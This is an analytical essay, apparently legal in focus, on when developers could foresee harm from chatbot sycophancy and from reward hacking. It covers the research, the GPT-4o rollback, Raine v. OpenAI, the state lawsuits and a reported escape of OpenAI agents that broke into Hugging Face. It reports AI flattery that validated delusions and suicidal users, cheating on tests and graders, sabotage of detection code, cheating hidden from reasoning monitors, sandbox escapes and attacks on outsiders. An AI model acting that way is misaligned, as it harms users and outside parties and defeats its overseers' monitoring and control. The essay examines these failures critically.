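Developers train assistants partly on human judgments. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. The assistant then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

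If raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the preference model learns to favour them too, and training can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose raters choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. The preference model will score the flattering answer higher, and training that rewards only this score pushes the assistant towards flattering every time. Developers counteract this by also rewarding other qualities, such as accuracy.

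Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, checked whether raters really have this preference. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic had used in training and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted this formula to the raters' choices:

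P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much that feature swayed the raters, and σ converts the total into a probability. The probability is 50% if the answers don't differ on any feature, and a single feature moved it by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

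The researchers also tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic answer.

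Raters' preferences are only part of the explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three collections of human preferences, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A developer can know that its model flatters people without knowing exactly why, which makes it harder to say which fix a careful developer would have used.

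### From laboratory tests to commercial assistants

The researcher Ajeya Cotra warned about sycophancy in 2021, and Perez and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe the 2022 tests in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. In each test, an imaginary user introduced themselves, revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and asked a multiple-choice question with no correct answer. Perez and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones echoed the user's view more. Training on human feedback did not reduce the echoing and sometimes increased it.

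In August 2023, Wei, Huang and their colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated these tests on Google's PaLM models. Moving from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8%, and moving to 540 billion increased it by another 10%. The researchers also asked about absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected almost all of them, but tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum.

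But a footnote in the same paper reported that the commercial chatbots ChatGPT and Bard had not shown significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments. For about two months, a company could have cited this competitor's research in its defense, as grounds for thinking that finished products were largely free of the problem.

Sharma and colleagues removed that excuse in October 2023 by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks and finding sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more highly if the user claimed to have written it. They repeated a user's misattribution of a poem, although they could identify the right poet if asked. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with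 Meta's Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least.

October 2023 is therefore a reasonable date from which to treat flattery as a known problem among companies that build large assistants. The researchers also published their tests, so any developer could run them on its own model.

Wei and colleagues had already found a partial remedy, which was to give their models extra training on examples in which the truth of a statement did not depend on the user's opinion. This took little computing time, from about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model to six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Afterwards the models repeated users' opinions up to 10% less often, and the larger ones almost stopped endorsing wrong sums, but the smallest began to endorse all of them. The method addressed a narrow form of sycophancy, and nobody had shown that it would stop a chatbot from encouraging a bad decision.

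### What flattery does to people

Researchers studied models that give up correct factual answers, a nuisance when the question is about rice production, before they measured what happens when a model tells people that they have behaved well. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this social sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms the user's actions or self-image instead of a factual claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model flatters the user by contradicting them.

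Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science* in March 2026, reporting that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For one set of questions, the researchers chose 2,000 posts from an online forum where strangers judge who is to blame in a quarrel, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions that included forging a supervisor's signature.

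The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

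The experiments measured opinions and intentions immediately after one conversation, and the researchers deliberately chose fairly mild conflicts. The results are good evidence that flattery distorts ordinary judgment, but weak evidence about how months of it affect a suicidal teenager.

Since people prefer the chatbot that misleads them, a developer can't rely on satisfied users to detect the problem. A neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the advice's effect, and neither did telling participants that an AI had written it, so a label saying "this is an AI" would not be much of a safeguard.

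A developer sued over events in 2024 might argue that earlier research had covered only agreement about facts. That argument has some force for emotional validation but is weaker for praise, because Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that assistants overpraised users' own work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became the main model behind ChatGPT in May 2024, and OpenAI revised its personality several times over the following year. One revision went wrong, and OpenAI published two posts about it in which it was unusually candid about how it tests its products.

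According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

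OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, although the company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Some of the experienced staff who talked with the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy.

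OpenAI therefore had to choose between good figures and a few employees' unease. It trusted the figures and later described this as "the wrong call". The user trial was particularly unsuited to detecting this fault because it mainly measured whether people liked the model, and Sharma and colleagues had warned 18 months earlier that people sometimes prefer sycophantic answers.

The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

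- On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation.
- On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Meanwhile, users posted alarming examples. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several. One user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another reported that after an hour's conversation ChatGPT insisted they were a messenger from God. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, so the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".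 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### What OpenAI knew before and after

The most useful sentence for a plaintiff is in OpenAI's longer post, dated 2 May, where the company wrote that it had "had discussions about risks related to sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while". This is an admission of actual knowledge before the update, and it concerns GPT-4o itself rather than language models in general. OpenAI's published rules for its models also included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The admission is weakened by its lack of a date, since "for a while" could mean two months or the whole year since the model's launch.

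Georgetown Law listed questions that OpenAI's posts left open, including what the company's internal research and messages contained about sycophancy before 25 April and who approved the release. A plaintiff could seek those documents in discovery. An email from 2024 describing the problem would be much stronger evidence than a blog post written after the event.

OpenAI would have difficulty defending the release under the Hand test. Georgetown Law points to two sets of sycophancy tests that anyone could already download, so the burden of running one was tiny. Delay would also have been a small burden, because the previous version worked well enough for OpenAI to go back to it.

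OpenAI could still argue that the public tests would have missed the problem. Those tests mostly measured whether a model agreed with false statements or overpraised a piece of work, whereas the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. An expert witness could largely settle the question by running the same tests on the withdrawn version, if OpenAI kept a copy.

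After 2 May 2025, no company offering a chatbot to the public can plausibly plead ignorance of the risks of sycophancy. OpenAI had announced that it could raise concerns about "mental health, emotional over-reliance, or risky behavior", and the episode was widely reported. Its competitors had as much reason to take notice as a hospital that read Professor Macintosh's warning about ampoules in 1951.

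The post also lists improvements, but plaintiffs may not be able to use them to prove that the company was careless earlier. American courts generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as evidence of that, though they may accept it for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to confide in it, and received encouragement and practical information about suicide. Their claims include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

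They describe sycophancy as one of several features that made Adam dependent on GPT-4o, along with its memory of past conversations and its imitation of human empathy. As evidence, the complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update released after Adam's death, so the quotation does not establish how the model behaved while he was using it or what the company knew then. The admission about earlier discussions would be stronger evidence for his parents.

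The complaint's negligence claim alleges that it was "reasonably foreseeable" that vulnerable users would become psychologically dependent on ChatGPT and turn to it in a crisis. Its failure-to-warn claim relies on a California rule that covers dangers "known or knowable" from the science available when the maker distributed the product. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known of severe risks when it released GPT-4o, based on warnings from its safety team, its moderation technology, industry research and records of harm to users.

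Industry research is good evidence that OpenAI knew about flattery by May 2024. The safety team's alleged warnings are less relevant. According to the complaint, OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into one week to launch a day before Google, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this would help prove that the company was careless. But the complaint describes staff objecting to rushed testing, mainly of misuse and catastrophic risks, and does not allege that anyone warned about flattery or dependence.

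The moderation records are potentially the most damaging evidence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded his age. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own computers and could have changed it on any day, so a court could ask what a careful company would have done in March 2025 as well as in May 2024, when OpenAI released the model. The records could help answer that question for March 2025, but they could not prove what OpenAI knew at release because they did not exist yet.

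A score in a database may not count as a company's knowledge if no employee has seen it. OpenAI might add that, according to the complaint itself, the same software gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero, and ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources. But a company that builds software to detect self-harm has already recognised the danger, so it would be strange if it could avoid responsibility by never looking at the results.

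The complaint also criticizes how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. It cites a document OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next major model, GPT-5. In single-question tests, GPT-4o had handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time, but in longer conversations that fell to 73.5%. OpenAI published the lower figure after Adam's death, so his parents would have to persuade a court that a careful developer would have tested long conversations earlier. The duty to test in *Borel* supports them, since long conversations were a normal way of using ChatGPT.

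All this is one side's account, and a court would have to test it against the full conversations and OpenAI's records. Tech Justice Law, which represents Adam's parents along with another firm, has filed about a dozen other complaints against OpenAI in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the courts have combined many of them in one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. Coordination could make differences in timing easier to see, because cases involving similar products used at different times will rely on much of the same evidence about what OpenAI knew.

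### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair business practices, and also asked the court to treat ChatGPT as a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has a section headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them", which alleges that "since at least 2023" the defendants have known that the model might give advice on committing crimes when it receives unsafe input. This knowledge is easy to prove because the source is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. But knowing that refusals can fail, which is relevant to a case about jailbreaks or mass shootings, does not establish that the defendants knew the model might flatter users.

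Other evidence in that section is too general to show when OpenAI learned that its chatbot encouraged delusions. For example, Florida quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Even if a court accepted that he meant it, the remark would not establish that date.

Where the complaint discusses sycophancy, it describes it as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025 and "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". OpenAI says that several well-meant changes combined badly. The quick withdrawal of the April update fits OpenAI's account better, at least for that update. But negligence does not require intent, so a developer that disproves the manipulation claim may still have been negligent.

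Florida's figures need careful interpretation. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Many of those answers were presumably harmless, and the analysis has no human comparison, unlike Cheng and colleagues' study. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the messages ChatGPT sent to Allan Brooks, whom it had persuaded that he had made a great mathematical discovery. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of them and flattered him in 91%. These percentages are strong evidence about what happened to Brooks, but one extreme case can't establish how common such conversations are.

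On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states present sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also argue that whistleblowers had made OpenAI aware of the dangers. The suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent judgments of the evidence. Nine state courts could still reach different conclusions about what OpenAI knew, as the English judges did in the factory noise cases.

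Many of the claims resemble those that states had brought against Meta over social media and teenagers, which Meta settled in August 2026. Like the Guess settlement over SQL injection, the Meta settlement gives later plaintiffs a model for their allegations but does not prove them.

In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. That response concerns its current products, but much of the alleged harm happened earlier. OpenAI addresses the past more directly in the Florida State University case, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument would be harder to make about a user whose messages OpenAI's own software had repeatedly flagged.

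### Flattery, dependence and crisis

Plaintiffs have the best evidence on flattery, which researchers had replicated and found in several companies' products by October 2023. But a court may doubt that a developer who knew its chatbot flattered users too much should have foreseen a death.

Dependence is closer to the injury, and the evidence for it is later and less complete. In a May 2025 post, OpenAI mentioned existing research on "emotional reliance" that was not yet part of its release tests, so some of its staff already suspected a problem. The company also wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Florida cites a 2025 MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier and more dependent on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so that finding alone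 does not prove that ChatGPT made anyone lonely. This evidence supports a date in early or mid-2025 for dependence, unless internal documents prove that OpenAI understood it sooner.

The danger to people in crisis was foreseeable without research into sycophancy. Anyone who offers a conversational product to millions of people can expect some of them to be suicidal, and OpenAI already tested answers about suicide. The newer discovery was that a model could answer a single question safely and still fail during a long, affectionate conversation. OpenAI's published figures on such failures are from August 2025.

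A plaintiff who describes the danger as flattery can therefore show that it was known early, but the death then looks remote. If the plaintiff instead describes it as a chatbot gradually validating a user's suicidal thoughts, the death is plainly foreseeable, but the developer can say that researchers documented the pattern only recently. Plaintiffs like Adam's parents do best to rely on the danger to people in crisis, which was serious and long known, and to use sycophancy to explain why the usual safe answers failed.

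### What a careful developer would do

The obvious precaution against sycophancy is to test for it before release. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to do so, and to let problems with a model's personality block a release even when users liked the new version. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Two months later Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. Even so, free tests existed, a public failure had shown why testing mattered, and the best-known chatbot company had committed to it. A developer that released a consumer chatbot in 2026 without testing for sycophancy would have had little defence.

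Dependence is harder to prevent, because the qualities that cause it also make the product pleasant to use. Adam's parents say OpenAI should have warned about it and given parents guidance on supervising their children. A warning might have helped them more than Adam, since learning that an AI had written their advice made little difference to the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study. OpenAI introduced some parental controls in September 2025, a month after the suit. Florida complains that the controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that the free version does not check users' ages.

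The parents want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically. They point out that it already refused to reproduce copyrighted books and song lyrics, so OpenAI had the technology to stop a conversation. This shows that blocking was feasible, but not that it was the right response. Refusing to recite lyrics does little harm, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person could leave them with no one to talk to. Refusing to discuss methods while directing the person to human help seems safer than cutting them off.

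OpenAI could also have had people review the worst cases. Reviewing every flagged user would have been a real burden under the Hand test, because with 500 million weekly users, software that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would produce half a million false alarms a week. Reviewing only accounts with more than 20 flagged messages in a week would have meant far fewer reviews. On the complaint's figures, that threshold would have caught Adam's account by April 2025, and a lower one would have caught it sooner.

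## Reward hacking: from a boat-race game to the Hugging Face intrusion

In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI used those points as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more likely if it earned a high score. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

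Points seemed like a sensible measure because a boat that races well usually hits many targets. But training reinforces any behavior the agent finds that raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with racing. Sycophancy comes from the same kind of training, which uses raters' approval as a proxy for good advice.

The boat that went round in circles in a racing game harmed nobody, but in July 2026 OpenAI models looking for the answers to a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI accepts that its models cheat and that it has known this for years. It is harder to say whether OpenAI should therefore have expected them to harm outsiders.

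### From anecdotes to a definition

Researchers had named the problem before it appeared in the boat-race game. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, listed reward hacking among five practical research problems. Its example was a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, and so might stop looking.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of real cases of reward hacking. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on another block and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, people judged through a camera whether a simulated robot hand was grasping an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

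The list worked as a form of replication, since the cases came from many laboratories using different methods. This makes 2018 a reasonable date for when the failure became accepted knowledge among people who trained agents by reinforcement learning. But most of the cases came from games and simulations, and no one could tell from the list how often the failure happened.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues supplied a formal definition in 2022, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguished the true reward, which captures what the designers want, from the proxy reward that they actually use. Write J for the average reward that a way of behaving earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that

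J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) but J_true(A) < J_true(B).

If circling earns 120 points in the boat race and racing earns 100, circling scores higher on the proxy, although only racing finishes the course.

They also proved that if the agent can behave in any way, including at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every way of behaving exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every behaviour the same score. Other safe proxies exist when the list of possible behaviours is limited. A court therefore shouldn't blame a developer for failing to write a perfect reward, but it could still blame a developer who left open a route that was easy to close, such as access to the answer file.

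In the same year Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the damage grows, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones and checked the results with the large one. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true quality followed the curve

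R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, and at α/β the whole gain has gone. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. A developer who watches only that score will think that training is going well long after it has begun to do damage. The experiment used a model as a substitute for people, so the exact curve may not carry over to real users, but it did give developers a reason to check their rewards against something independent.

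### How often current models cheat

By 2025 developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, and these models cheated too. That June, METR published counts in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It caught OpenAI's o3 cheating in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a large set of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR thought the rate was likely higher on the second set because the model could see the scoring code. When METR asked o3 to make a program faster in one of the tasks, the model rewrote the timer that measured the program's speed.

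These were only the cases METR detected, so the true rates may have been higher. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and o3 answered no every time, which makes it hard to blame the cheating on unclear instructions.

Reward hacking has since become serious enough to make capability tests unreliable. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently say how capable the model was. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the July intrusion.

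Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* presents evidence that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

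Anthropic deliberately set up the conditions for cheating, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary commercial model would do this. The study matters to the date of knowledge because, from November 2025, a developer could no longer assume that a model that learned to cheat in training would do nothing beyond that.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for a more general habit. They took versions of o3 from several points in a training run that included no safety training, taught each one that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, and observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. Safety training might have changed that result, and the study came out too late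 to show what OpenAI should have known in the spring. But it helps explain how training on many separate tasks could produce a model that seeks the grader's approval in a new one.

### What the precautions achieve

The simplest precaution is to fix a task once someone finds that a model can cheat on it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the July incident that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. But it discovered one hack only when it investigated the intrusion. In that training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the set-up to get the original, copied it and received a high reward, so training strengthened the behaviour.

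An agent may cheat when it cannot do a task honestly. In May 2026 OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet exercise that required files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break through the restriction. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks but that the scale of its training makes it hard to catch them all. It now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely.

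Developers can also put the scoring code where the agent cannot change it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this with two openly available models on three machine-learning tasks. When the agents could edit the code that calculated their score, they tried to tamper with it in about half of the runs. Scoring the work with a protected copy stopped the tampering from succeeding but increased running time by 25–31%. The models were weak by current standards. The tampering rate is also an average over two versions of the agent in equal numbers, so it may hide a large difference between them.

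Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripts designed to cheat. Stopping them took two measures together, protecting the score and blocking access to the test answers, because with only one in place the scripts could still either change the score or read the answers during training. These measures would not necessarily have helped in July 2026, because the experiment excluded attempts to escape from the workspace.

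A stranger remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. When Anthropic's researchers tried this in the November 2025 study, the model kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with doing wrong. Anthropic said it had begun to use the technique on Claude. The technique takes little work to apply, but it reduces only the consequences of reward hacking.

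Finally, a developer can audit how its models earn their rewards. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that such a monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intentions. The monitor is therefore more useful for detecting cheating than as part of the training reward.

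By mid-2026, then, developers had several partial precautions and OpenAI was already using some of them. It had not applied them everywhere.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it never intended to release. The company switched off the filters that normally block hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain the models.

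The agents got out of that environment and reached the internet. When OpenAI disclosed its part in the affair on 21 July, it explained that they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and had broken in to find them (OpenAI, 2026). The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' behavior reward hacking and names it as a primary cause of the incident.

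The agents spent days attacking another company without improving their scores. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but their reasoning showed that they expected the grader to check their method as well. OpenAI's version of the grader did not. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but carried on. Others refused to take part.

OpenAI's later account includes a series of warnings:

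- In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and they found that agents were misusing an internal service. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of that service. It took the service offline and closed the weaknesses it knew about.
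- On 7 July it resumed the tests.
- Between 11 and 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face's working systems.
- On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, and the next day it made the connection with Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed this up as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the people in charge of responding on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. That may well be true, but it would be a poor defence, because American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, and some of OpenAI's employees had known for weeks.

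The company also seems to have misclassified the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and only later as a result of how the models behaved. In July it responded as one would to a security issue, by closing the hole and restarting the test. Someone who saw the problem as a model that keeps looking for holes would want to know why it does so before restarting the test.

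Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, checked part of this account during six days of work at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI remains the main source for what its staff saw in May.

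### What OpenAI could have done

Stopping the test would have been the least burdensome precaution. Microsoft needed months to repair Copilot while customers were using it, but no customer depended on ExploitGym. Under the Hand test, the burden would have been a delayed measurement, and a run in which the agent steals the answer has little value as a measurement anyway. OpenAI had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in.

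Monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved those monitors after the event, knowing what to look for, so the claim may somewhat overstate what monitoring would have caught at the time. The omission is still hard to justify. OpenAI had good reason to turn off filters that would have distorted the results, but monitoring without intervening does not change what a model can do. A plaintiff could compare an unmonitored hacking test to the unattended barge in *Carroll Towing*.

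OpenAI could also have examined the tasks more closely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Impossibility may not fully explain this difference, because difficult tasks also kept the agents working for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. But removing the unsolved tasks, or letting agents give up, would have taken little effort.

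Specialists differed over how careless the testing was. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, called it "totally normal", though he thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard said that it seemed neither well isolated nor well monitored. Both spoke before OpenAI published its full report. Their opinions are compatible, because a test can be normal for the industry and still be careless, as Hand held about tugs without radios.

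### Whether cheating on tests made the intrusion foreseeable

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It further alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

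The number would be more useful with dates. Eighty incidents found before July would be powerful evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem, whereas incidents it found afterwards by searching old records would mostly show what it could have found earlier. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had used other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials in May, in unrelated work. If nobody noticed at the time, the same question arises as with the automatic flags on Adam Raine's messages.

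California's case relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, so it may never produce a ruling on negligence. California alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI says its own security alert came first.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This has some weight as a defence against blame, because a court will want to know what other careful developers were doing. But if every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly say that it was unforeseeable. OpenAI had already acknowledged in its technical report that reward hacking is a long-standing problem and is present "in all current frontier LLMs".

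Still, the concession covers less than California needs. Most reward hacking consists of finding an answer on a public website or in an old version of the code. Someone who knew only the boat-race and timer examples would not have predicted a break-in at another company. In a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the incident "absolutely wild". OpenAI could also point out that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, like the invisible cracks in *Roe*.

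That last argument is weaker than it looks. ExploitGym tests whether models can discover and exploit software flaws. A developer running such a test cannot reasonably assume that the surrounding software has no undiscovered flaws, or that the models won't exploit them. The investigator's surprise also matters less, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and intrusion into other people's computers is the kind of harm one would expect if models escaped a hacking test.

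OpenAI also had more specific warnings. As Nolan recounts, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped from a test environment, although the researchers had told it to try. In May, OpenAI reported that one of its own models had got around restrictions to post results on a public website instead of an internal channel. Both incidents showed that a model could get past the barriers meant to contain it, though neither involved an attack on an outsider.

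The better date for OpenAI is therefore 27 June 2026, rather than 2016 or July 2026. By then at the latest, its staff knew that agents with their hacking filters switched off were misusing its network during a hacking test, and a reasonable developer would have taken the danger to outsiders seriously. It was widely known by 2018 that models cheat, and by June 2025 that commercial language models do, but that knowledge alone did not make an intrusion foreseeable. There is a fair argument for late May, when a team first saw agents reach the internet without permission, though that one observation would have justified an investigation more clearly than a complete halt.

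### A duty before release

OpenAI never sold the research model or offered it to the public. That would be an obstacle in a product liability case, which normally concerns something the maker has put on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that European regulation may also fail to cover the model that OpenAI blames.

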